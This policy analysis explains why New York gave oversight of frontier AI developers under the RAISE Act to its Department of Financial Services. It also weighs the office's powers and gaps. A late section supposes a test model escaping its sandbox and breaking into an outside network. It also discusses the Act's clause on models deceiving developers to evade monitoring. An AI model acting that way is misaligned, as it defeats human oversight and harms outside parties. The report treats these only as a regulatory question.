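# Why New York chose its Department of Financial Services to oversee frontier AI

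## What the Department of Financial Services had done before 2025

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law that requires the companies building the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or begun training such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A new office inside the Department of Financial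 Services (DFS), the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will oversee these companies. Why did New York give the job to a financial regulator, and was that a good idea? Officials have said little publicly about their reasons, so this report starts with the department's record.

DFS dates from October 2011, when the legislature merged the state's Banking Department and Insurance Department. Asrow (2026), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget*, traces them to 1851 and 1859 respectively. Kaitlin Asrow testified as acting superintendent, or head, of DFS. Asrow's predecessor, Adrienne Harris, ran the department from 2021 to 2025 and is the main source on its condition in those years. Harris (2025), in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2026 Executive Budget*, describes the merger as a response to the 2008 financial crisis, meant to create a single, more efficient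 regulator for the whole industry.

By 2025 the New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) supervised over 3,000 institutions with nearly $10 trillion in assets. Its *Response from DFS on X Money Letter* (2025) divides these into more than 1,900 insurance companies, with over $6.4 trillion, and more than 1,300 banks and other financial firms, with over $3.3 trillion. The institutions include 15 of the banks that regulators worldwide treat as systemically important, as well as student loan servicers and credit reporting agencies. The institutions DFS supervises fund it through assessment fees.

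### How DFS supervises a firm

Supervision starts with a licence. The DFS letter replied to two legislators who had written about a possible application from the payments business of X, the social media company. According to the letter, anyone applying to transmit money in New York must show that they are financially sound and ready to comply with the rules on money laundering, cybersecurity and consumer protection. The applicant must also post surety bonds, and the people who control it must pass criminal background checks.

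DFS can examine a firm it has licensed, inspecting its records, systems and staff, without first alleging a violation. For banks, this power comes from section 36 of the Banking Law (New York State Senate, *Examinations; right of inspection; penalties for refusing to permit examination*). The superintendent may examine any state banking organisation, bank holding company or licensed lender whenever she judges it advisable, and must examine every banking organisation at least once a calendar year. She can extend the interval to 18 months for a well-run bank with less than $1 billion in assets. Examiners look into the bank's financial condition, its management's policies, its compliance with the law and anything else the superintendent prescribes. A firm that refuses an examination pays a penalty for each day it refuses. The resulting reports are confidential and exempt from subpoena, but the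 superintendent may publish one if she thinks the public interest requires it.

Insurers come under a separate statute, the Insurance Law. Section 309 lets the superintendent examine an insurer as often as the superintendent thinks expedient, and normally requires an examination every three years for a New York property and casualty insurer, according to the New York State Senate's *Examinations of insurers; when authorized or required*. Public.Law's *N.Y. Insurance Law Section 309* gives the interval for life insurers as five years. The superintendent starts an examination with an order that sets its scope and may then appoint the examiners, according to Justia's *Examinations; How Conducted* (2025). Smaller licensees, such as check cashers, have their own provisions. Check cashers must give DFS free access to their offices, books, safes and vaults under Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section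 372-A*, and DFS can question people under oath.

All of these powers depend on a firm being in the business of finance. If a company only does business with a bank, section 36 lets DFS examine it only after a judge finds the examination necessary to learn whether the bank's capital is impaired or its depositors are in danger. This limit would apply to an AI developer that sells software to banks.

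When examiners find a problem, they can require the firm to fix it. If the firm does not, or if the problem is serious, the supervisors can act themselves or pass the case to the department's enforcement division, which investigates. Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the firm accepts a penalty and agrees to correct the problem. Harris reported nine such orders against health insurers over what they charged patients for mental health and addiction treatment. DFS closed 117 enforcement actions between August 2021 and February 2025, with more than $418 million in penalties.

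DFS imposed its biggest penalties earlier, on very large banks. In August 2014 it fined Standard Chartered $300 million because the bank's anti-money-laundering controls had failed on potentially high-risk transactions for clients in Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates. In January 2017 it fined Deutsche Bank $425 million for breaking the state's anti-money-laundering rules.

The department's routine work has been less impressive, and much of the evidence for this comes from Harris. By her account, the department she joined in 2021 was underfunded and understaffed, had years-long backlogs, and still relied on Lotus Notes and Excel. It had not taken on a class of trainee examiners since 2018. The worst example is livery insurance, which covers for-hire cars. The dominant company in that market has been insolvent since 1979. The Insurance Law sets a three-year interval for examinations, but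 in 2024 DFS published its first examination reports in nearly four decades on the largest livery insurers. Harris was presenting a turnaround and asking for money, so she had some reason to make the earlier years look bad, but these are specific and embarrassing facts for a superintendent to volunteer. She also reported that the department had added 548 new staff since January 2022 and cleared more than 30,000 backlogged filings. In February 2025 she still called it under-resourced, with a staffing target well below the one it started with.

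### Part 500, the cybersecurity regulation

Part 500, the DFS cybersecurity rule, is closer in form to a safety rule for AI developers than anything else in the department's record. It took effect on 1 March 2017 and covers anyone who operates under a licence or similar authorisation in New York's banking, insurance or financial services law. The New York Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) shows the deleted wording beside the new.

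The rule requires each firm to assess the threats to its own systems and data, and to base its security programme on that assessment. The firm must defend those systems, detect and respond to intrusions, and recover from them. It must also appoint a chief information security officer, who reports to the board in writing at least once a year. The original rule required a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) every year and a vulnerability assessment twice a year, but a firm could skip both if it had effective continuous monitoring. The 2023 version removed that exception, so every firm above the small-business threshold must now run a yearly penetration test from both inside and outside its network, along with automated scans.

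By 15 April each year the firm must report to DFS on its compliance. Until 2023 it simply certified that it was in compliance. Since then it has had to either certify that it materially complied during the previous year or admit that it did not, list the sections it failed to meet and give a timetable for fixing the failures. The chief executive and the security officer both sign, and the firm keeps the supporting records for five years in case examiners want them. This seems a sensible design, because a firm with a problem can report it honestly, and if the firm hides the problem, its chief executive has signed a false statement.

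Incidents run on a shorter clock. A firm has 72 hours to notify DFS once it determines that a cybersecurity incident has occurred, which means an event that

- it must report to some other government body,
- is reasonably likely to do material harm to its normal operations, or
- has put ransomware into a material part of its systems.

In 2023, DFS added the ransomware test for reporting incidents and required firms to keep the department updated as facts emerge. A firm that pays a ransom must tell DFS within 24 hours, and within 30 days it must explain why it had to pay and what alternatives it considered. The RAISE Act gives AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, the same time DFS gives firms to report a cybersecurity incident.

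The 2023 amendment also created a class of larger firms, called Class A companies, which must commission independent audits of their security programmes, though the auditors may be internal. A Class A company has at least $20 million in yearly revenue, counting all of its own business but only the New York business of its affiliates. Together with those affiliates, it must also have more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in worldwide revenue. For firms of every size, a single failure to meet an obligation counts as a violation. When DFS sets a penalty, it considers the firm's good faith, its history, the harm to consumers and whether the firm ignored problems that examiners had already raised.

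These changes took more than three years to go from first draft to full effect. DFS published three drafts between July 2022 and June 2023 and considered more than 1,200 comments, according to Privacy + Security Academy's *NY DFS Amended Cybersecurity Regulation Overview* (2024), and the last requirements came into force in November 2025. Firms had many chances to object and plenty of time to adapt, which is good practice for bank security but may be too slow for frontier AI, where developers release new models every few months. Even so, over half of the states have adopted the regulation, by Harris's count.

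Some of this experience applies to AI. The RAISE Act requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering. A regulator that has enforced Part 500 since 2017 should be able to judge those descriptions. But Part 500 protects a firm's own systems and its customers' data. It does not address whether the firm's product could help a stranger make a biological weapon, one of the main dangers the RAISE Act addresses.

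### The BitLicense

The best precedent for giving DFS an unfamiliar technology to oversee is virtual currency. In June 2015 (Blockworks, *New York comptroller says the financial regulator ‘needs to do more’*), the department began requiring companies that dealt in virtual currency in New York to hold a licence, the BitLicense. It was the first state framework of its kind, and DFS created it by regulation, without waiting for a statute. Applicants had to supply fingerprints, tax and financial information and an assessment of their money-laundering risks. Once it had licensed them, DFS continued to supervise them, including their cybersecurity.

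Firms complained that the process was slow and laborious, and some, notably the exchange Kraken, left the state in protest (Schwartz, 2023, *New York crypto bill exposes rifts among key regulators*). In the Brookings Institution's *Fireside Chat with Superintendent Adrienne A. Harris* (2022), Harris acknowledged the industry's complaint that a licence "just takes too long" and said she was hiring people to speed things up without lowering the standard. Accounting Today's *NY comptroller criticizes regulator's crypto oversight prowess* reports that four years passed between one applicant's risk assessment and its licence. Such a delay hurts the applicant, and it also means that DFS may have approved the firm on outdated information.

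By early 2025 the virtual currency team had grown to more than 60 people, including specialists in blockchain technology and money laundering. Asrow, who oversaw the unit from 2022, says its headcount tripled, which suggests it started with around twenty. To help pay for the growth, DFS proposed charging virtual currency firms for their supervision, according to Markets Media's *NY Aims to Collect Supervisory Costs From Virtual Currency Firms*.

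The department was also slow to enforce the virtual currency rule. Harris told legislators that the first actions for violations came under her leadership, so there were none in the rule's first six years. A later case involved Genesis Global Trading, a broker licensed since 2018. Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $8 million settlement with Genesis Global Trading* (2024) reports that Genesis surrendered its BitLicense and paid $8 million in January 2024 over an inadequate compliance programme that breached both the virtual currency rule and Part 500.

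Other parts of the state government were also dissatisfied. The State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, audited the programme from April 2022 and published his findings in January 2024. According to CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024), his auditors found missing fingerprints and financial information, licensees that fell short on cybersecurity, and that DFS had lacked adequate procedures for licensing and examining these firms for much of the period they studied. DFS replied that the problems predated Harris and that it had already dealt with them, but the auditors said several remained. The attorney general's office told Schwartz that DFS had not overseen a lending arrangement between the exchange Gemini and another Genesis company, the lender that later went bankrupt.

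The department's defenders point to results. Ritchie Torres, a New York congressman, called DFS "the most effective and exacting regulator of crypto" in the world. Maria Vullo, superintendent from 2016 to 2019, argued that well-regulated companies are the ones that prosper, because bad actors leave. Defenders most often cite FTX, the exchange that collapsed in 2022. Harris credits her experts with keeping it out of New York, along with Voyager and Celsius, two other failed crypto firms. Schwartz writes only that DFS had not approved FTX's American arm before the trouble at its parent became widely known. That could be because DFS saw the risks or because it was slow, and it's hard to tell which from the outside.

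DFS did learn a new technology, but it assembled most of the staff to run its rule some seven years after writing it. More recently, it moved faster with pharmacy benefit managers, the middlemen between drug makers and health plans, which the legislature put under its oversight in 2022. By February 2025 the department had hired more than 25 specialists, adopted three sets of regulations, licensed every such company operating in the state and begun to examine them. But pharmacy benefit managers' business is much closer to insurance than AI developers' is, and DFS already knew a good deal about them as a health insurance regulator.

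### Guidance on AI in 2024

DFS had also dealt with AI directly. In 2024 it issued guidance for insurers that use AI to decide whom to cover and what to charge. A model can reproduce old biases against particular groups, so DFS told insurers to make sure that theirs did not discriminate. That October it issued guidance on the cybersecurity risks that AI creates for financial firms, such as deepfakes and other tricks that persuade employees to let an attacker in. A third document covered virtual currency firms that use AI to handle customer service and complaints. Asrow developed all three and also set up an internal committee on AI policy.

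This gave DFS some experience with AI, but its guidance governs firms that use AI, not firms that build it. The RAISE Act applies to frontier developers, which excludes companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. An insurer that sets its prices with a purchased model therefore answers to DFS under the 2024 guidance but has no duties under the Act. Before the Act, the model's developer had no obligations to DFS, although Part 500 required the insurer to check the developer's security if the developer handled the insurer's confidential data.

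## How oversight moved to the financial regulator in 2025

The version of the RAISE Act that the New York legislature passed on 12 June 2025 gave DFS no role. The Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze?* explains that before releasing a frontier model, a developer had to write a safety protocol, publish it and send it to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which prepares the state for disasters, terrorism and cyberattacks. The division and the attorney general could also demand the unredacted protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Developers also had to report serious incidents to both offices, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

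Under the bill, only the attorney general could punish violations, by suing for up to $10 million the first time and up to $30 million after that. The bill banned the release of any model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The ban would have been hard to enforce, because the attorney general would have had to persuade a judge that a particular model was too dangerous to release, possibly before it had hurt anyone.

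### Objections to the June bill's enforcers

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, doubted that the state could make such judgements. In *Regulatory Misalignment and the RAISE Act* (2025), written nine days before the bill passed, he argued that attorneys general are usually short of money and staff, and that New York's would need enough people with technical skill to enforce the law evenly. A stretched office might pursue smaller labs and leave the biggest ones alone because they have the best lawyers. Frazier also worried about the courts, since state judges get little training in technical subjects. If the first few rulings rested on a misunderstanding of AI, later judges might feel bound to follow them.

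The Reason Foundation made almost the opposite complaint in *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, arguing that state officials would have too much power. Because the legislature had not defined "unreasonable risk" or given examples or probability thresholds, the attorney general and the agencies would decide what the law meant. The foundation got some of the bill's numbers wrong (it put the casualty threshold at 100 million people), but its objection doesn't depend on them.

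Both critics were attacking the June bill, which had no DFS office. The amended Act, in the text published by the New York State Senate, creates one and makes large developers pay its costs in proportionate shares. This answers the financial part of Frazier's objection, because the state can hire specialists without taking funds from the attorney general, though it isn't guaranteed to find them. The attorney general still has to bring the main lawsuits, before the same judges.

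The amended Act's narrower requirements help the attorney general more. The Act no longer bans releasing unreasonably risky models. Instead, the attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement about its risks, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. A missing document is much easier to prove than an unreasonable risk, although it may still take an expert to tell whether a company followed its framework. Frazier's worry about small labs also matters less now, because these penalties apply only to large frontier developers. But Frazier wanted Congress to regulate frontier AI, so no state office would have satisfied him completely.

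The Reason Foundation has less cause to be pleased. The phrase it disliked most is gone, but the new office can write regulations and may consider requiring more reports from developers. This gives the executive branch more room to shape the rules, and it moves some of that power from an elected attorney general to a superintendent whom the governor picks. From 2028, the legislature will get an annual report with any changes to the law that the office recommends, but legislators have no vote on the regulations.

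### The negotiation

A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will then pass agreed changes, known as a chapter amendment. In November 2025, Alex Bores, the Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act with state senator Andrew Gounardes, told Tech Brew that he expected formal talks on such changes to begin soon (*New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety bill*). Bores had been sending drafts to the major developers since August 2024 and had amended the bill twice, in May and June. He discussed the bill's history and opponents at some length in the interview but did not discuss DFS.

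Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Governor Hochul first wanted to replace the bill's whole text with the wording of SB 53, the frontier AI law that California had adopted that September. According to two people who had read her edits, her version defined large developers by revenue, where the legislature had used spending on computing power, so a company could train a powerful model and avoid the main duties until its revenue reached the threshold. It had no ban on releasing dangerous models, required incident reports only after harm had occurred and capped fines at $1 million. California already imposed these duties on the same companies, so one of the sources saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill.

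Opponents of the bill were spending heavily. The American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent more than $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in New York. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), had $100 million from venture capital firms and AI companies. Its funders included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The week Lapowsky reported Hochul's offer, the super PAC released an ad attacking Bores, who was running for Congress.

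One of Lapowsky's anonymous sources had a "gut reaction" that the super PAC had scared Hochul, but this was a guess, and Bores, on the other side, had recently held a fundraiser that brought in $250,000 for her campaign. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that donations "have no impact on government decisions". According to the same sources, Hochul's proposal went further than Tech:NYC, the local industry group, had asked, since Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's. Industry pressure may well explain why Hochul wanted a lighter law, but nothing in this reporting connects it to the choice of DFS.

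According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer, the sponsors could not accept it, and the talks seemed to stall. The two sides reached a deal in the week before her deadline. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, Bores describes negotiations that week among himself, Hochul and Gounardes. The sponsors accepted California's text as the base and gave up the ban on dangerous releases and the test based on computing costs. In return, they kept the 72-hour deadline for incident reports, compared with California's 15 days, and got fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

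On 19 December, the day Hochul signed the bill, Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the revised version would create a regulatory office under DFS and charge developers an assessment fee. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes that neither the earlier versions of the bill nor California's law had such a fee. Bores introduced the amending bill in the Assembly on 6 January 2026.

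### Who proposed DFS

The journalists and lawyers who covered the negotiation did not report who proposed DFS, or when. Hochul's first offer may have included it. SB 53 names a California agency, so a New York copy would have needed a local replacement, but Lapowsky's sources did not say which agency that was. DFS may equally have come up in the last week of the negotiation.

There is some evidence that each side proposed the DFS office. Gounardes counted the office among the sponsors' gains, telling reporters that it had broader authority than anything in California's law. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, write that DFS would regulate developers, but less broadly than the sponsors had hoped. That could mean the sponsors asked for a stronger DFS office, or only that they wanted a stronger law.

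DFS is part of Hochul's own administration, and she had just put Asrow, who wrote its AI guidance, in charge from 18 October (Insurance Journal, 2025). Hochul's next budget proposed an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which Asrow described to legislators in February 2026 as a stand-alone office "supported by DFS". So the governor seems to have considered the department a suitable place for technology oversight. Perhaps the sponsors pushed for a dedicated office and the governor's staff decided where to put it. This inference fits what both sides have said, but no one involved has confirmed it.

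### The reasons officials gave

Hochul explained her changes in a memorandum when she signed the bill. Berman and Oberfield quote her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In a later passage, reproduced by Davis Wright Tremaine, she promised "a new office to receive these reports and help facilitate transparency and safety". That explains why she wanted an office, but any agency could have housed it, and the passage doesn't mention DFS.

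The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), names DFS. It lists the office's tasks, says developers will fund it, and presents the office as one of several ways New York went beyond California. Bores and Gounardes did not explain there why they or Hochul chose a financial regulator.

The closest thing to an explanation comes from *What rules has New York placed on AI?* (2025), an article on the local news site FingerLakes1. It reported that state officials said the choice built on the department's experience regulating complex, high-risk industries, but it didn't name the officials or quote them directly. It also reported Asrow's comment that DFS had already helped shape responsible AI use in financial services and was ready to expand that work.

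These points are reasonable but thin. New York's health department oversees hospitals and its environmental department oversees chemical plants, so experience regulating complex and risky industries would qualify either of them too. Asrow's comment is more specific to DFS, but it concerns banks and insurers that use AI, and the head of a department that has just gained new powers is unlikely to say the department is unready.

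The state Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January 2026. No senator spoke about it, according to the transcript in the New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2026). The Assembly passed it on 11 March, as BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* records.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the signed version because it gave two large states similar laws, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. That reason doesn't extend to DFS oversight, which is one of the ways New York's law differs from California's.

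### The alternatives to DFS

The move to DFS can't be explained only as part of bringing the bill into line with California, which is how MultiState presents it. California relies on its Office of Emergency Services, which Davis Wright Tremaine lists as the enforcement body under SB 53. New York's nearest equivalent is the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, which already had a role in the June bill. Both texts under negotiation gave a role to an emergency agency. Since the negotiators chose a financial regulator instead, someone must have wanted DFS, or at least not wanted the division.

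The case for the division is that it deals with emergencies, and the Act is about biological weapons, large cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. If a developer reported that a stranger had used its model to work on a pathogen, an emergency agency would know whom to call and how to organise a response. But most of the work under the Act will be slower. Someone has to read safety frameworks, notice what they leave out, write regulations and send out bills, year after year. An agency built around emergencies has less practice at this, and an office that mainly receives reports could easily end up just filing them.

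The attorney general can sue companies and is elected separately from the governor, which would help if a governor wanted to go easy on a favoured industry. But lawsuits usually begin after something has gone wrong, and the Act is supposed to help the state spot problems beforehand. Frazier's point about staffing applies here too. The final deal left lawsuits to the attorney general and gave the routine work to DFS, which seems sensible.

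A new, independent AI agency could have hired for this job alone, and its leaders would not have had to divide their attention between AI and banks or insurers. But it would have had to build everything from scratch, including its payroll and rulemaking procedures. Frazier cites the California Privacy Protection Agency, created to administer the state's privacy law, which missed important rulemaking deadlines and so delayed enforcement of some provisions. New York had about a year between the December deal and the date the law takes effect. An existing department can also be slow. DFS took about seven years to assemble most of its virtual currency team.

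DFS was already set up to supervise companies. It writes regulations, bills firms for the cost of overseeing them and receives incident reports under Part 500. Its experience with billing may best explain why the negotiators chose it. The December deal included both the DFS office and a fee on developers. If the negotiators wanted developers to pay for their own oversight, DFS was an obvious choice because it has long been funded by assessments on the firms it supervises. No official has given this as the reason.

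As the law firm Alston & Bird notes, the Act lets DFS oversee large AI developers whether or not they work in finance. But nothing in the department's record had prepared it to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. The Act partly makes up for this by letting the office share incident reports with other government bodies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The homeland security division can therefore still hear about an emergency, but it no longer has a guaranteed role.

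## What the 2026 law gave the department, and whether the job fits

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the chapter amendment that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, sets up an office that reports to the DFS superintendent and carries out the Act. The office can collect a good deal of information and write rules, but it has little power to punish.

### The office's powers

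A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the office and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. This is a registration rather than a licence, because the Act has no clause that lets the office turn away a developer whose models are dangerous. By contrast, DFS can refuse to license a money transmitter that isn't financially sound.

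Every frontier developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so it can't gain time by putting off the decision. The report need only give the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Marian Waldmann Agarwal, a partner at the law firm Morrison Foerster, says companies may struggle with the deadline because they are usually still working out what went wrong.

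The 72-hour deadline was in the June 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), before DFS had any role, so it probably wasn't borrowed from Part 500. The match is convenient for DFS, but it isn't evidence of why the negotiators chose the department.

Large developers must also send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer asks for another reasonable schedule and the office agrees. They could be the office's earliest warning of trouble, since companies use their models internally before releasing them.

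The office can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of New York's if the federal one is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal standard must send the office copies of its reports. The law firm Davis Polk noted in its analysis of the signed Act that no such federal standard existed yet. The office's annual report will include anonymised information about the incidents it has reviewed.

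Of the office's powers, rulemaking could expand the most. The office can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the Act, after public notice and comment. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's law gives its agency no comparable power. The Act suggests a few extra reporting requirements, such as having developers submit information after an incident and copies of their frontier AI frameworks, which describe how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers otherwise only have to publish their frameworks on their websites, so until the office writes a rule, it sees the same redacted versions as everyone else.

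### Who enforces what

DFS enforces the paperwork and the fees, and the attorney general enforces nearly everything to do with safety.

| What a large frontier developer did | Who acts | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Filed no disclosure statement, or left false information in it | DFS, after a hearing | $1,000 a day |
| Did not pay its fee on time | DFS, after a hearing | An amount equal to the fee owed |
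| Failed to publish or send a required document, made a false statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, failed to report an incident, or broke its own framework | Attorney general, in court | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

A company that went a year without registering would owe DFS $365,000, which is less than a tenth of 1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general might be able to treat the missing statement as a document the company failed to send, and sue for up to $1 million, but the Act doesn't settle this.

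The Act has no penalties for smaller frontier developers that fail to publish a transparency report or report an incident. Under the June bill, the attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). The amended Act mentions only fines, although it preserves any remedies that exist under other laws.

The attorney general can sue a developer for hiding an incident, but incident reports now go to DFS. The DFS office must consider passing them on to the attorney general but may decide not to. If the office is slow or reluctant, the attorney general will have to rely on published documents and the news.

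### Can DFS examine an AI developer?

DFS can't examine an AI developer the way it examines a bank. The Act doesn't let the office inspect a developer's records, systems or staff, and it doesn't require a developer to hand over records on request.

In 2025, New York's lawmakers put lenders that offer "buy now, pay later" loans under DFS. The New York State Senate's *Superintendent authorized to examine* (2025) lets the superintendent examine those lenders' books and records, compel them to produce documents and question people under oath. The RAISE Act has no equivalent clause. It may be missing because lawmakers deliberately conceded it to the developers, or because the negotiators started from California's text.

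The June bill was stronger here. It let state officials see almost all of a developer's safety protocol on request, and it required developers to record their test results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The amended Act requires a developer to keep the unredacted versions of its published documents for five years, but does not specify who may ask to see them.

DFS has a general power to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders for testimony and documents. Under the New York State Senate's *Attendance of witnesses; production of documents and records* (2014), anyone the superintendent authorises to conduct "a hearing or investigation" can issue one, and ignoring it without just cause is a misdemeanour. The RAISE Act requires a hearing before DFS imposes a penalty, so DFS should be able to subpoena records about a disputed filing or an unpaid fee.

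It is less clear whether DFS could open an investigation into a developer's safety testing. Public.Law's *N.Y. Financial Services Law Section 301* (2014) gives the superintendent any powers that other state laws confer, which would include the RAISE Act, but the investigations it describes concern consumers of financial products. A separate subpoena power, in Public.Law's *N.Y. Banking Law Section 38*, covers only the superintendent's duties under the Banking Law, and the RAISE Act is part of the General Business Law. DFS could reasonably argue that an office required to review incident reports must be able to investigate them, though a developer could reasonably answer that the legislature would have said so. Even if DFS won, it would need an investigation to justify each subpoena, whereas its bank examiners can inspect a bank without suspecting a problem.

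The office could probably require developers, by regulation, to submit their full frameworks or answer detailed questions after an incident, because both are forms of reporting. A court would probably want clearer authority for a regulation that let the office send inspectors to a developer's premises.

Lawyers told their clients to expect something like bank supervision. Jason Loring, in *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, predicted "similar examination intensity" to Part 500, with detailed document requests, comprehensive reviews and consent orders that force companies to change how they operate. He published this on 2 January, four days before Bores introduced the amending bill, and based it on the department's reputation. The law's text doesn't support the prediction. DFS can ask for documents, but it has no clear right to most of them. It can review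 only what developers publish or send. It also has little leverage to negotiate a consent order, because it can't sue over a safety failure. New rules could bring the prediction closer to the truth, but they would have to supply most of the powers it assumes.

Vivek Mohan, a partner at Gibson Dunn, was more cautious in Cybersecurity Law Report. He thought the move to DFS brought a "supervisory mindset" and expected the department to enforce the filing and fee requirements vigorously. But he found it unclear how it would enforce the vaguer parts of the law, such as which incidents developers must report. His view fits the Act much better, since filings and fees are what DFS can enforce.

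### A break-in during testing

Suppose a developer is testing a new model's hacking skills, and the model gets out of the test environment and breaks into an outside company's network. It copies some files before the developer notices and shuts it down, and nobody gets hurt. Does the developer have to tell DFS?

The Act defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorised access to, or changes to or theft of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
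- harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk (unless the developer was running a test designed to elicit the deception)

The developer did lose control of the model, but that doesn't count unless someone is injured. The break-in might count as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the Act's definition of catastrophic risk covers. But the definition also requires a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A few copied files fall far short of that, and a drop in the victim's share price wouldn't count towards the $1 billion, because the Act excludes lost equity value.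 DFS could argue that a small break-in is a larger risk starting to materialise, but this stretches the wording.

The developer may still have to report the incident as deception if the model disguised its activity to fool the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, because the developer designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception. But the developer would have to decide whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it didn't. If the model broke in without deceiving anyone, the developer has no duty to report.

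Under the June bill it probably would have had one. That bill counted a model acting on its own other than at a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, as a safety incident if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, told Cybersecurity Law Report that this could cover even a very small increase in risk, and that the amended wording gives companies a bit more certainty. He has a point, but the amendment also drops the reporting of harmless escapes, which a safety regulator would most want to hear about because they show that the controls failed before anyone got hurt.

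Suppose a New York bank suffers the same intrusion. None of the Part 500 tests for a reportable incident requires an injury. If the copied files held customers' personal data, the bank would very likely have to notify another agency, and would therefore have to notify DFS too. If the model only reached an isolated server with nothing important on it, the bank might not have to report. Even then, DFS can ask for all the documents relevant to the bank's cybersecurity programme, so examiners could still find out about the break-in.

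So if the outside company in the example were a bank, DFS could learn of the break-in from the bank while the developer that caused it reported nothing. The bank might not know that an AI model was responsible. The office could try to close this gap with a rule on near misses, using its power to consider additional reporting.

### Does the job fit the department's mandate?

The objection to DFS starts with its statute. The New York State Senate's *Department of financial services* (2014) lists the department's goals, which include enforcing the banking and insurance laws, keeping financial firms sound, protecting depositors and policyholders, and reducing fraud. Preventing a pandemic or a large cyberattack isn't among them. DFS can still legally take on that work, because other laws can give the superintendent new duties. But an agency's goals affect whom it hires, what it measures and which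 problems its leaders worry about.

None of the lawyers whom Cybersecurity Law Report interviewed objected to DFS on these grounds. The sharpest critic among them, Bradford Newman of Eversheds Sutherland, thought that federal law should replace the states' AI laws, so he was objecting to the Act and not to DFS. The case against the department's mandate is therefore a general one about financial regulators. A bank supervisor mainly asks whether a firm can absorb its losses, and can check this in the firm's accounts. But a financially sound AI developer could still have a model that helps someone make a pathogen. A bank's owners also lose their money when it fails, so they share some of the supervisor's interest in keeping it sound. An AI developer's owners have less of that incentive to prevent a catastrophe, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

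The case for DFS is that different industries need similar oversight. Davis Wright Tremaine makes a version of this argument, noting that DFS has led on cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek the same role in AI. The Act requires a developer's framework to cover ten subjects, and several would be familiar to a bank examiner: internal governance, security, incident response and the use of outside assessors. The Act doesn't require the office to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A regulator that mostly checks whether companies have a serious plan and report their failures needs less scientific knowledge than one that approves models.

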